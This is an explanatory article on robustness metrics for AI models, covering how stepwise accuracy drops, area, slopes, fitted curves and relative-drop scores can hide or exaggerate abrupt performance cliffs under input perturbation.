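# Measuring Whether AI Models Degrade Gradually or Abruptly: Stepwise Performance-Drop Metrics and Their Pitfalls

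## What it means for a model to degrade gradually

Robustness testing means making an AI model's inputs worse on purpose and measuring how much worse its answers get. A tester might blur photographs, mix traffic noise into recorded speech or put typing errors into exam questions, and count how many answers are still right. Many testers do this in steps, from light damage to heavy, because they want to know how a model fails as well as how often. Some models get worse little by little, which engineers call graceful degradation, while others hold up well and then collapse. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), written for people who test AI systems for the US Department of Defense, includes graceful degradation in its definition of a robust model.

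Suppose two image classifiers each label 90% of sharp photographs correctly and 40% of very blurry ones. Someone who tests only these two levels of blur would see no difference between the classifiers. The table adds invented results for the levels in between.

| Severity level | 0 (clean) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model: accuracy (%) | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
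| Steady model: stepwise drop (points) | – | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cliff model: accuracy (%) | 90 | 88 | 86 | 44 | 42 | 40 |
| Cliff model: stepwise drop (points) | – | 2 | 2 | 42 | 2 | 2 |

A perturbation is a controlled change to a model's input or surroundings, usually one that should leave the right answer unchanged. Blur and typing errors are two types of perturbation. Blurring a photo of a dog, for example, doesn't change the correct label. A severity level is a numbered position on a scale of perturbation strength, with 0 for the unchanged input. A(k) is the model's accuracy at level k, and A(0) is its clean accuracy. A degradation curve plots A(k) against k or against a physical measure of the perturbation's strength.

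The stepwise drop is the accuracy lost between one level and the next, A(k−1) − A(k). A cliff is a single step that accounts for most of the accuracy lost over the whole range. Unlike the first model in the table, the second has a cliff, because the step from level 2 to level 3 accounts for 42 of the 50 points it loses.

Level numbers are labels that the tester picks. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of artificially damaged photographs, has five levels. *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms* (Swingler, 2022) uses 30 levels for each of 14 perturbation types, with the strength of each type tuned by experiment so that accuracy would be near zero at the last level. Level 15 of fog is therefore barely comparable to level 15 of blur. Fading the colours to grey was an exception to the near-zero target, since all three models still classified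 about 80% of greyscale pictures correctly. A physical measure, such as the angle of a rotation, is less arbitrary where one exists.

Real curves are messier than the two in the table. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that simulates camera and sensor faults, also describes plateaus, where the model has already lost the information it needs and further damage makes no difference. A plateau often means the score has hit its floor, the level below which it cannot fall. This is about 10% for a model guessing among ten equally common classes. Some curves also contain a reversal, a step at which accuracy rises even though the perturbation is stronger.

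### Why the shape matters in use

For example, a model might use images from a camera whose lens slowly gets dirty. With the steady model, monthly spot checks show 80% accuracy, then 70%, and someone cleans the lens. With the cliff model, the same checks show 88%, then 86%. That drop seems minor, but with the next layer of dirt the model loses about half of its correct answers.

The steady model also leaves a safety margin. An engineer who misjudges the conditions by one level loses ten points, whichever level it is. With the cliff model, she could lose two points or 42 from the same mistake, and she may not know which. This is why NRTK treats cliffs as particularly concerning. The model has a narrow operating range, and a small change in conditions can greatly affect its performance. Broadcasters use the term "cliff effect" for the way a digital television picture stays perfect as the signal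 weakens and then disappears, instead of fading as an analogue picture does. Designers of radio links allow for a "fade margin", the amount of signal a link can lose before its performance drops below the required threshold.

The warning that a gradual decline provides is useful only if someone checks for it. Measuring accuracy requires known correct answers, which a system in daily use often lacks, so a slow decline could go unnoticed and do harm for months.

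The cliff model can still be the better choice. At levels 1 and 2 it beats the steady model by 8 and 16 points, so it is better if conditions never get worse than that. The choice also depends on how much accuracy the job needs. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, give the example of a handwriting reader that sorts mail. If it gets more than 5% wrong, the mistakes cost more than the labour it saves. They argue that differences in accuracy below the minimum a job needs hardly matter, because nobody will use the system.

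In the table, if the job needs 85% accuracy, the steady model fails at level 1 and the cliff model lasts through level 2. If the job needs only 50%, the steady model lasts through level 4 and the cliff model still lasts through level 2. Brown and colleagues want models to degrade gracefully, but they also want testers to favour models that tolerate larger perturbations before dropping below a required accuracy. These two goals can conflict, as they do at 85%, where the cliff model tolerates the larger perturbation even though the steady model degrades more gracefully.

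### Typical damage and the worst possible damage

The example applies the same ordinary blur to every photograph, so it is an average-case test. Such tests use random or typical damage to estimate how a model will cope with conditions like sensor noise and bad weather. A worst-case test searches for the most harmful change to each input within a size limit, usually by running an optimisation procedure against the model. These changes can be too small for a person to notice.

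In a worst-case test, an input counts as correct only if no permitted change makes the model get it wrong. Raising the size limit adds new changes and removes none, so true worst-case accuracy can never rise, though average-case accuracy can. In practice, the search may miss a change that makes the model fail, and measured worst-case accuracy is then higher than the true value.

Each input has a breaking point, the smallest perturbation strength at which the model gets that input wrong. Worst-case accuracy at a given strength is the share of inputs whose breaking points lie beyond it. A sharp drop in this accuracy as strength increases means that many inputs have breaking points close together.

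Brown and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of test, including the worst-case one when an attack is unlikely, because it may expose weaknesses that random damage misses. That seems right, as long as nobody presents one result as the other. McCoppin and colleagues drew worst-case curves for two versions of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The ordinary version declined steeply, while a version trained on attacked images declined gracefully. This is good evidence about attacks of that kind, but it doesn't establish how either version would perform in fog.

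### Right answers and unchanged answers

Consistency measures whether a model gives the same answer when the input changes, even if that answer is wrong. A classifier that labels a wolf as a dog in a sharp photograph and at every level of blur is perfectly consistent but has zero accuracy on those images.

Consistency is appealing because testers can measure it without an answer key. They compare the model's answer on the damaged input with its answer on the clean one. Brown and colleagues describe a closely related property, which they say people sometimes call smoothness or stability. Inputs that are close together should produce outputs that are close together. This property is reasonable to want, but a model that gives the same answer to every input also has it.

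If accuracy falls by some number of points, at least that percentage of answers must have changed. When the cliff model goes from 86% to 44%, at least 42% of its answers are different. But many answers can change while accuracy stays flat. If a perturbation turns ten right answers in a hundred into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same, but consistency is at most 80%.

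A changed answer is sometimes also a lost correct answer. Swingler used 590 images, all chosen because ResNet50 labelled them correctly when clean, so any change in ResNet50's answer meant it had lost a correct one. The other two models in the test may have mislabelled some of the clean images, so their changed answers were not necessarily lost correct ones.

Some robustness measures record only the smallest change to an input that flips a model's label. McCoppin and colleagues object that such measures suit deliberate attacks on single images better than natural damage. They don't distinguish a model whose accuracy stays high but imperfect once the damage passes a certain strength from one whose accuracy falls much further.

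### Older curves of the same kind

Pharmacologists have long drawn curves like these by giving increasing doses of a drug and recording the response. They often summarise the result by the half-effect dose, or EC50, which produces a response halfway between the baseline and the maximum. A common formula for the curve is the Hill equation, in which the share of the maximum effect at dose d is dⁿ / (dⁿ + EC50ⁿ), and the exponent n sets the steepness.

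Two drugs can have the same EC50, the dose that produces half the maximum effect, even if one takes effect gradually as the dose rises and the other abruptly. With Hill coefficients of n = 1 and n = 8, half that dose produces 33% of the maximum effect for the first drug and 0.4% for the second. Double the EC50 produces 67% and 99.6%.

Pharmacologists also distinguish graded curves, which show how strongly a subject responds, from quantal curves, which show what share of a population responds at all. An accuracy curve is closer to a quantal curve because it counts the inputs on which the model has failed, with a near miss counted the same as an absurd answer.

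Speech researchers get their curves by adding noise, which they measure by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 0 dB, speech and noise are equally powerful, and lower numbers mean more noise. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reviewed tests of people and machines on similar material. With car noise at 10 dB, people got about 1% of words wrong, while a good recogniser that adapted to the noise got 12.8% wrong. In another test, spoken-digit recognisers that made no adjustment for noise went from about 2% errors in quiet to almost 100% at 0 dB. These two measurements don't show whether performance fell gradually or dropped abruptly somewhere in between.

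Droppo, Deng and Acero (2001), in *Evaluation of the SPLICE Algorithm on the Aurora2 Database*, tested a noise-removal method on strings of spoken digits across a range of noise levels, using a recogniser trained on clean speech. Word accuracy was 99.0% on clean recordings. As the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 20 dB to −5 dB in steps of 5 dB, accuracy was 98.0%, 96.0%, 91.6%, 80.0%, 53.4% and 20.5%. Every drop is bigger than the one before, and the last is 33 points. That last drop is only 42% of the total loss, so the curve steepens but has no cliff in the strict sense.

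A related idea in statistics is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data that has to go bad before a formula such as the mean can give a worthless result. Davies and Gather (2005) trace it to work by Frank Hampel in 1968 and 1971, with a simpler version for finite samples following in the early 1980s. For example, the numbers 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 have a mean and a median of 30. Replacing just one of them with a large enough number can make the mean as large as you like, so the mean's breakdown point is one in five. Doing the same to the median requires replacing three of them, so its breakdown point is three in five.

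In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) consider the classical breakdown point very pessimistic because it describes the worst contamination possible. They propose instead the smallest fraction of the data that someone would have to alter to shift the result by a chosen amount. They also measure the largest shift that a given number of altered values can cause. One bad value can shift the median of those five numbers by 10, two can shift it by 20, and three can shift it without limit. The largest possible shift therefore follows a curve, which in this small case rises gradually and then becomes unlimited at the breakdown point. The new measure is still a worst-case one, but it also covers damage that falls short of total failure.

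The analogy with AI testing is imperfect because a breakdown point concerns a few completely wrong data points, while a robustness test usually damages every input by a limited amount.

### From a curve to a number

A tester can publish the whole degradation curve or reduce it to a score, but a score can hide how performance fell. Both models in the table have an average accuracy of 60% over levels 1 to 5 and an average stepwise drop of 10 points. In the speech test, Droppo and colleagues report an average accuracy of 83.8%, which covers 20 dB to 0 dB and leaves out −5 dB, where the recogniser did worst. Including it would lower the average to about 73%.

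*Measuring Speech Intelligibility with Romanian Synthetic Unpredictable Sentences in Normal Hearing* describes the two numbers that hearing tests usually use: the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener understands half of the material, and the slope, which is the number of percentage points gained per extra decibel. The slope shows whether the change is gradual or abrupt. But these two numbers describe a curve well only if it is a smooth S-shape, which a degradation curve with a plateau or a reversal is not.

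Scores that depend on a minimum accuracy have a different weakness, which is that changing the minimum can change which model ranks first. McCoppin and colleagues compared four classifiers of small photographs under attack, scoring each by the area under its curve up to the point where accuracy fell below the minimum. With the minimum above about 95%, the ordinarily trained model ranked first. Between 85% and 95%, a model trained against weak attacks ranked first, and as the minimum was lowered further, the top rank went to models trained against increasingly strong attacks.

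Publishing the full profile avoids these problems, and Swingler argues that doing so is as important as reporting performance on clean images. But three models and 14 perturbation types produce 42 accuracy curves, and Swingler began by averaging them into three.

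## What stepwise-drop scores measure and what they lose

The obvious way to turn a degradation curve into a single number is to average its stepwise drops. With severity levels 0 to L there are L drops, and their average is

[(A(0) − A(1)) + (A(1) − A(2)) + … + (A(L−1) − A(L))] / L = (A(0) − A(L)) / L.

When the drops are added together, every accuracy between the first and the last, such as A(1), appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. This is called a telescoping sum. The average stepwise drop is therefore the total loss divided by the number of steps, which a tester could work out without running any of the levels in between. It can't show whether accuracy fell gradually or abruptly.

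### Three curves with the same average

The table gives accuracies for three invented models, with several scores for each.

| | Even decline | Late cliff | Early cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at levels 0 to 5 (%) | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 | 90, 89, 88, 87, 86, 40 | 90, 44, 43, 42, 41, 40 |
| Average stepwise drop (points) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean accuracy, levels 1 to 5 (%) | 60 | 78 | 42 |
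| Area under the curve, divided by 5 (%) | 65 | 83 | 47 |
| Fitted slope (points per level) | −10 | −7.4 | −7.4 |
| Largest step (points) | 10 | 46 | 46 |
| Where the largest step falls | all steps equal | level 4 to 5 | level 0 to 1 |
| Collapse point at 80% of clean accuracy | level 2 | level 5 | level 1 |
| Concentration index | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

All three models lose 50 points in five steps, so the average drop is 10 points for each and can't distinguish them. Averaging the absolute changes doesn't help, because the result is the same for any curve that never rises. Dividing each drop by the preceding accuracy stops the intermediate accuracies from cancelling, but the result is more misleading. The average becomes 14.9% for the even decline, 11.6% for the late cliff and 12.1% for the early cliff, so the gradual model looks worst.

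The fitted slope, the largest step and the concentration index each separate the even decline from the two cliffs but give both cliffs the same value. Mean accuracy, area and the collapse point separate all three models. However, these scores reflect how early accuracy falls, so a model with a cliff at the right step can score the same as one that declines evenly. In the earlier blur example, the cliff model loses 42 points in its third step but has the same mean accuracy as the even decline.

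### Mean accuracy, area and slope

If d(k) is the drop from level k−1 to level k, the mean accuracy over levels 1 to 5 equals

A(0) − [5d(1) + 4d(2) + 3d(3) + 2d(4) + d(5)] / 5.

The first drop counts five times as much as the last, because it lowers the accuracy at all five levels. This weighting is often sensible. Two forecasting models can have the same error under the worst sensor fault even though one began to deteriorate much sooner. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) averages error over the whole range of severity to capture this difference, which a test at the worst fault alone would miss.

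The area under the curve is the sum of (A(k−1) + A(k))/2 over all the steps, and dividing it by the number of steps gives a percentage. The result always equals the mean accuracy plus half the average stepwise drop, so it adds no information about the curve's shape. This is also why it is 5 points higher than the mean for every model in the table.

In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) scores networks that run on noisy hardware by relative area, which is the area under a network's accuracy curve divided by the area under an ideal curve. In the ideal curve, the noise in training always matches the noise in use. A score of 1 means the network matches the ideal throughout. A score of 0.8 could mean that it is slightly worse at every noise level, or that it matches the ideal until its accuracy drops abruptly.

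The fitted slope comes from the straight line that best fits the points by least squares:

slope = Σ (k − k̄)(A(k) − Ā) / Σ (k − k̄)²,

where k̄ and Ā are the averages of the levels and the accuracies. With levels 0 to 5, this works out as minus a weighted average of the five drops, with weights in the ratio 2.5 : 4 : 4.5 : 4 : 2.5. The weights are symmetric, so the early and late cliffs have the same slope. They are also smallest at the ends, so both cliffs have a gentler slope than the even decline. The model with the cliff in its third step has a slope of −12.3, which is steeper than the even decline. A tester who sees a gentle slope can't conclude that there is no cliff.

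No choice of weights would fix this. If five models each lose all 50 points in a single step, and the step is different for each model, the average of their curves is exactly the even decline. A score that adds up the drops with fixed weights must therefore give the even decline the average of the five models' scores. Unless all five tie, at least one abrupt model scores better than the gradual model and at least one scores worse. This applies to the average drop, mean accuracy, area and slope.

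Ranking models avoids calculating drops, but it can rely on the same assumption as a slope. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, ranked 1,174 image classifiers by accuracy on clean images and again on noisy ones. They treat a model that climbs the ranking as more robust. They justify this by assuming that accuracy falls almost in a straight line as noise increases, so models with gentler slopes overtake those with steeper ones. An abrupt drop breaks that assumption, and comparing clean images with one range of noise can't reveal such a drop.

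Models that start with a low rank can also rise more places. One classifier fell from 74.9% to 58.4% and rose 506 places. Another fell less, from 85.8% to 76.6%, but it started in 141st place and rose 86 places. Kim and colleagues caution against interpreting a single rank change on its own, and they use the measure to compare similar pairs of designs.

### The largest step and the collapse point

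The largest step is a better guide to abruptness. In both cliff models it is 46 points, or 92% of the total loss, compared with 20% in the model that declines evenly. Reporting where that step occurs distinguishes all three models and shows engineers which conditions to avoid.

The collapse point is the first level k at which A(k) is below q × A(0), where q is a fraction the tester picks. With q at 80%, the limit for the models in the table is 72% accuracy, and they collapse at levels 2, 5 and 1. With q at 50%, the limit is 45%, and the even decline and the late cliff both collapse at level 5. The collapse point is useful for deciding when to stop trusting a model, but it doesn't show whether accuracy fell abruptly or gradually.

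In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) use a collapse point that doesn't depend on a chosen fraction. They test models that use sensor readings to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure, such as tyre temperature. They simulate ten kinds of sensor failure at 20 severities, in one sensor at a time. The collapse point is the lowest severity at which any failure of any sensor makes the model no better than always guessing the training data's average. This is a sensible limit because a model that does worse than a constant guess isn't useful. But the worst combination of sensor and failure type sets the score, so a model could have an early collapse point because of a single sensor, even if it copes well with failures in all the others.

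If a model never becomes that bad, its collapse point is undefined. Brandt and colleagues therefore average the models' ranks across datasets instead of their collapse points, and models that never collapse tie for the best rank. Dropping the undefined cases and averaging the rest would have removed the best results.

### A concentration index

Another way to measure abruptness is to ask how unevenly the loss is spread over the steps. Divide each drop by the total loss to get its share, square the shares and add them up:

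C = Σ [d(k) / (A(0) − A(L))]².

For the even decline, five shares of 0.2 give an index of 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. For either cliff model, four shares of 0.02 and one of 0.92 give 0.85. If accuracy never rises, the index runs from 1/L, when all L steps are equal, to 1, when a single step accounts for the whole drop. The index is an illustration, not an established robustness score. Squaring avoids the problem with fixed weights because one large share counts for more than several small ones with the same sum. The index ignores the order of the steps, so it should be reported with the position of the largest step.

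The index is also unreliable when there are reversals, which are common in real results. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), for example, glass blur did the most harm at low severity and the least at high severity, on average over nine models that read images and text. With invented accuracies of 90, 70, 75 and 80%, which follow that pattern, the total loss is only 10 points, the shares are 2, −0.5 and −0.5, and the index is 4.5, far above its supposed maximum of 1. Expressing the largest step as a share has the same problem, because the first step accounts for 200% of the total loss. If the last accuracy equals the first, all the shares are undefined. If the total loss is small, random variation of a point or two can dominate the index.

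### The midpoint of a fitted curve

A tester can also fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the results and report where its middle lies. Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, did this for neural networks that might run on analog chips, which use less energy than digital ones but make random errors. They imitated the errors by adding noise to the values that pass between a network's layers. They then fitted a logistic function to accuracy at each noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise:

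F(σ) = a_min + (a_max − a_min) / (1 + e^((σ − μ)/s)).

Here a_max is the highest accuracy and a_min the lowest, which is normally chance. The midpoint μ is the noise level at which accuracy is halfway between the two. For LeNet-5, a small image classifier, tested on ten classes of photographs, μ was 1.62 without batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, and 1.95 with it. Borras and colleagues trained a separate network at each noise level in these tests, so the curve shows how much noise training can adapt to, not how a single trained network degrades.

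The parameter s sets how gradually accuracy falls. Accuracy drops from 90% to 10% of the way from a_min to a_max over a noise range of about 4.4 × s. The midpoint μ doesn't depend on s, so a network that fails gradually and one that fails abruptly can have the same midpoint, just as two drugs can have the same EC50. Reporting s as well as μ would show the difference.

Fitting a curve makes the midpoint less sensitive to one stray result than picking the measurement closest to the halfway accuracy, because the fit uses all the data (Wang, Borras and colleagues, 2025, *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*). It also gives an estimate of the midpoint's uncertainty. Wang, Borras and colleagues used midpoints to compare networks that store their numbers at low precision, and found that coarser rounding tended to raise the midpoint and lower the best accuracy.

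Klein found that this trade-off was large in VGG-11, a bigger image classifier. At full precision, its best accuracy was 87.7% and its midpoint was 0.154. An 8-bit version with coarse rounding had a 44% higher midpoint of 0.222, but its best accuracy was only 76.8%. The midpoint is relative to each network's own best accuracy. Halfway to chance is about 49% for the full-precision network and 43% for the 8-bit one, so the less accurate network has a lower threshold. Even coarser rounding reduced accuracy to chance, but the fit still produced a midpoint of 0.013.

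Some curves can't be summarised by a midpoint. Borras and colleagues also tested noise that multiplies values instead of adding to them. Without batch normalisation, accuracy sometimes fell to a plateau and then to chance, which takes two logistic curves to describe. With batch normalisation, noise with a standard deviation of up to 10 billion in some layers lowered accuracy by no more than 10 points, because the networks had learned to rely only on whether a value was near zero or large. For these results, Borras and colleagues reported the lowest accuracy instead of the midpoint.

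A logistic curve is also symmetric, with its steepest point exactly in the middle. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use a Gompertz curve, which isn't. They fit it to the growth in error at noise level x:

f(x) = d + (a − d) × exp(−exp(−b(x − c))).

The error starts near d and levels off at a, while b sets how quickly it grows. The curve is steepest at c, when the error has risen about 37% of the way from d to a. The curve also has a "knee", the sharpest bend before c, where slow growth ends. The knee seems close to what someone looking for a cliff would want.

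However, the knee depends heavily on the fit, and a curve can fit well overall but still be wrong at the bend. The fitted curves explain more than 99% of the variation in all the datasets. But for a network that diagnoses breast cancer, with noise on every numeric input, the fitted knee is at zero noise, where the curve gives 0.88 times the clean error instead of the correct value of 1.

Levene and Harris also compare datasets after rescaling every fitted curve to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison ignores how large the damage was. Their top-ranked network, which predicts cancer deaths, doubled its error at a noise level of 0.055, sooner than any of the other four. A network that diagnoses heart disease ranked fourth even though its error never doubled.

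### Relative drops

The relative drop at level k is 1 − A(k)/A(0), the share of clean accuracy lost. Many researchers call it the performance drop rate. It also works for other scores. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) applies it to ROUGE-L, which measures how much a generated text overlaps with a reference text.

The performance drop rate is relative, but *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "Drop Rate" for an absolute drop. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the performance drop rate is 25% and the absolute drop is 20 percentage points. Readers therefore have to check the formula before comparing two papers.

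The relative drop is undefined when clean accuracy is zero. This is rare for a whole dataset, but *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) studies drops for each question separately. A model's clean score is then 1 if it answers the original question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. In one example, a language model wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, but got the question right when it was typed in capitals. Its score rose from zero, so the relative drop is undefined.

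Researchers often leave such cases out, which biases the average. Suppose a model gets one question right and another wrong, and then gets half of the reworded versions of each question right. Its accuracy is 50% before and after. The first question has a relative drop of 50%, and the second question's relative drop is undefined because its original score was zero, so the average relative drop over the defined cases is 50%.

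Relative drops also give a rise between two scores more weight than the equivalent fall. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 scores 0.875, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 scores −7. Their average is about −3, which looks like a huge improvement even though the changes cancel out. This matters little if perturbations only make answers worse, but typing errors and rewordings usually improve some answers.

### Cohen's h

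Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h instead, an established statistical measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p − 2 arcsin √p₀,

where p₀ is the score on the original question and p is the average score on its altered versions. They divide h by π so that it runs from −1 to 1, with negative values for losses. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 scores −0.5 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 scores +0.5. Nothing is undefined, so no question has to be left out.

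They tested seven language models on factual questions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and statements that might be abusive. The altered versions had typing errors, changed capitals or new wording, and some of the passages came with an irrelevant second passage. The average normalised h was between −0.07 and 0 for every model and dataset. The average absolute value ranged from 0.04 to 0.18.

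On the factual questions, the accuracy of Llama3-Instruct (70 billion parameters) fell from 37% to 33%. Its average change was −0.04 with signs kept and 0.15 with signs ignored, because most of the changes cancelled out in the signed average. The signed average is useful for estimating how many answers will be right overall, while the unsigned average is better for measuring how much the wording matters.

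Cohen's h gives different scores to drops of the same size. A fall from 1.0 to 0.8 has a magnitude of 0.295, but a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 has a magnitude of only 0.141, because a given difference is easier to detect statistically when one of the proportions is close to 0 or 1. But a drop that is easier to detect isn't necessarily more harmful. If a model answers the original question correctly and gets one of five versions of it wrong, the resulting 0.295 already counts as "large" on the conventional scale, though Ackerman and colleagues intend that scale for averages over a dataset.

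This makes h poorly suited to finding abrupt drops. An even decline from 100% to 0 in steps of 20 points gives absolute h values of 0.30, 0.14, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.30, so it appears to have a sharp drop at each end. Averaging h over the steps doesn't help either, because the intermediate values cancel, as they do with accuracy, and only the first and last affect the result. The average has an absolute value of 0.072 for all three models in the table.

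When the original answer is right, h also has a correlation of about 0.995 with the relative drop, so it mainly helps when the original answer is wrong. Ackerman and colleagues note that h fits right-or-wrong scoring best and that other measures may suit continuous scores better. Their evidence comes from a few open models on three datasets.

### Dividing by clean error

Some testers divide the error rate under perturbation by the clean error rate, which reverses the effect of the starting point. If one model's error rate rises from 5% to 10% and another's from 30% to 40%, the relative increases are 100% and 33%, so the more accurate model looks three times as fragile. But the same models' accuracies fall from 95% to 90% and from 70% to 60%, which are relative drops of 5% and 14%, so the more accurate model now looks much sturdier. Both calculations are correct, but the first divides by clean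 error and the second by clean accuracy.

The heart-disease and breast-cancer networks of Levene and Harris show this with real data. Their error measure runs from 0 for perfect predictions to 1 for completely wrong ones. The breast-cancer network has a clean error of 0.020, which doubles at a noise level of 0.30. At the highest noise level, 1.0, its fitted curve reaches about 5.2 times its clean error, while the heart-disease network, with a clean error of 0.106, reaches only 1.9 times its own. The breast-cancer network therefore looks more fragile, but even at the highest noise level its error is 0.105, about half the heart-disease network's 0.205. The ratios would be misleading on their own, though the errors don't show which network is better either, because the two do different tasks.

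An error ratio also divides by the model's error on clean data, so it is undefined when that error is zero and unstable when it is close to zero. The mean corruption error, a common score for performance on damaged images, divides by another model's errors instead.

### The case for relative drops and for absolute drops

A fall from 90% to 80% and a fall from 20% to 10% are both ten points, but the second model has lost half of its correct answers. Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *CHAOS*, a test of models that answer questions about damaged charts, that two such models shouldn't count as equally robust. Relative drops capture this difference, which is the best reason to use them. They show how much of its original accuracy a model keeps, which is useful for comparing designs that start from different accuracies.

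Moured and colleagues try to combine relative and absolute performance in one score, which they average over severity levels:

R = 1 − (1 − A(k)) / [(A(k)/A(0))² + 1/A(0)].

The formula for R doesn't give the stated values of 1 when accuracy doesn't drop and 0 when the model fails completely. With a clean accuracy of 0.6, it gives 0.85 for no drop and 0.4 for complete failure. For complete failure it always gives 1 − A(0), where A(0) is the clean accuracy, so among models that fail completely, those with lower clean accuracy score higher.

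Absolute drops are useful because they reflect the number of extra mistakes. In both of the ten-point falls above, users get 100 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions, and if every mistake is equally harmful, the added harm is the same. An absolute drop is also defined when the starting score is zero, and a fall is the same size as the rise that reverses it. However, absolute drops can understate how much a weak model has degraded. A model with 30% accuracy on four-option questions loses all of its accuracy above chance when it falls just five points. The relative drop, at 17%, also understates this loss unless the tester first subtracts the 25% that guessing would achieve, which makes the drop 100%.

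Dividing drops by clean accuracy matters more when comparing models than when comparing steps within one model. Within one model, it divides every drop by the same number, which rescales the curve without changing its shape, so the largest step stays in the same place and accounts for the same share of the loss.

Both kinds of drop can also shrink because a model got worse on clean data. If a new training method lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 75% and leaves accuracy under blur at 60%, the absolute drop shrinks from 30 points to 15 and the relative drop from 33% to 20%. This is a realistic worry, since Brandt and colleagues tried three methods of making a model more robust to sensor failures, and all three worsened its performance on clean data. They report the average error under failures, the same average divided by the clean error, and the collapse point, and want people to read all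 three together. That is more sensible than merging them into one score, because a reader can see which one changed.

Another reason to report clean accuracy beside any drop is that it can closely track robustness. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on six datasets with 24 variations of wording and settings. They measured robustness mainly by how often a model gave the same answer under every variation, with the performance drop rate as a secondary measure. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. They suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

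That claim is too strong, because two models in the same study, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were within a point of each other in accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on only 56%. The variations were also mild and had no severity levels, so the results can't show whether either model degrades abruptly.

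## How averaging, level spacing and scoring can hide or create a cliff

Even a complete degradation curve can hide a cliff or make a gradual decline look like one. Each accuracy on the curve is an average over many inputs, and often over several perturbation types. The curve's shape also depends on how far apart testers put the levels, what they count as a right answer and how many questions they ask.

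### Averaging over perturbation types

Suppose a model's accuracy falls 50 points in a single step under each of five perturbation types, but at a different level for each type. The accuracies (%) are invented.

| Severity level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Noise | 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Fog | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
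| Glare | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Compression | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| Average | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

The average declines evenly, although the model never does. In fog, the model loses 50 points between level 2 and level 3 and none at any other step. An engineer who saw only the average would expect a ten-point drop with each extra level of fog.

A steep drop in the average is more reliable evidence about the individual types than a gentle one. If the average falls by 40 points at some step, the score under at least one type must fall by 40 or more there. When the average falls gently, scores under some types may still drop sharply. A gentle average can also hide reversals, because a rise under one type offsets falls under the others.

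*AgroVisNet* (2026) shows that different types of image corruption can do their damage at different levels. AgroVisNet is an image classifier that identifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd plants, with a clean accuracy of 99.57%. Under added noise it still scored 97.11% at level 2, then fell to 67.33% at level 3 and 20.16% at level 5. When the photographs were brightened, accuracy was already down to 90.21% at level 1 and fell to 23.85% at level 5. Brightening has the larger average drop over the five levels, even though noise leaves the model with lower accuracy at level 5.

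### Averaging over inputs

A separate curve for each perturbation type is still an average over inputs. If a model always gives the same answer to the same image, its answer for that image is either right or wrong at each level, so its accuracy on a single image can't decline gradually. If the model also stays wrong on an image after first getting it wrong, then it starts to fail on a tenth of all the images at each step of the even decline from 90% to 40%. The steepness of the curve shows how closely the levels at which images start to fail cluster together, not how the model fails on any one image.

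With random noise, a model may get an image right under one random pattern and wrong under another of the same strength. An accuracy of 60% could mean that the model gets the same 60 images in 100 right every time, or that it gets each image right six times in ten. Testing each image with several random patterns would show which is true. In the first case, an engineer could look for what the 40 images the model gets wrong have in common. In the second, taking several pictures and using the most common answer would help.

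Psychologists ran into this problem with learning curves, and William Estes set out the mathematics in 1956. *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a textbook chapter on modelling behaviour, illustrates it with 100 simulated learners who each attempt a task 120 times. Each learner stays at chance (50%) for a while, then improves rapidly in a straight line. The learners improve at similar rates but start at very different times, so the average curve rises smoothly from the first attempt even though no individual learner improves that way. The simulation closely matches a 1953 experiment in which rats learned to tell bright from dark.

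Estes worked out that the curves that keep their shape when averaged are those in which each parameter stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on the horizontal variable. For example, y = a + bx + cx² keeps its shape, but y = a + b·e^(−cx) doesn't, because c is inside the exponential. The logistic curve from the previous section doesn't keep its shape either, because its midpoint is inside an exponential. Averaging equally steep logistic curves with different midpoints gives a curve that is gentler than any of them.

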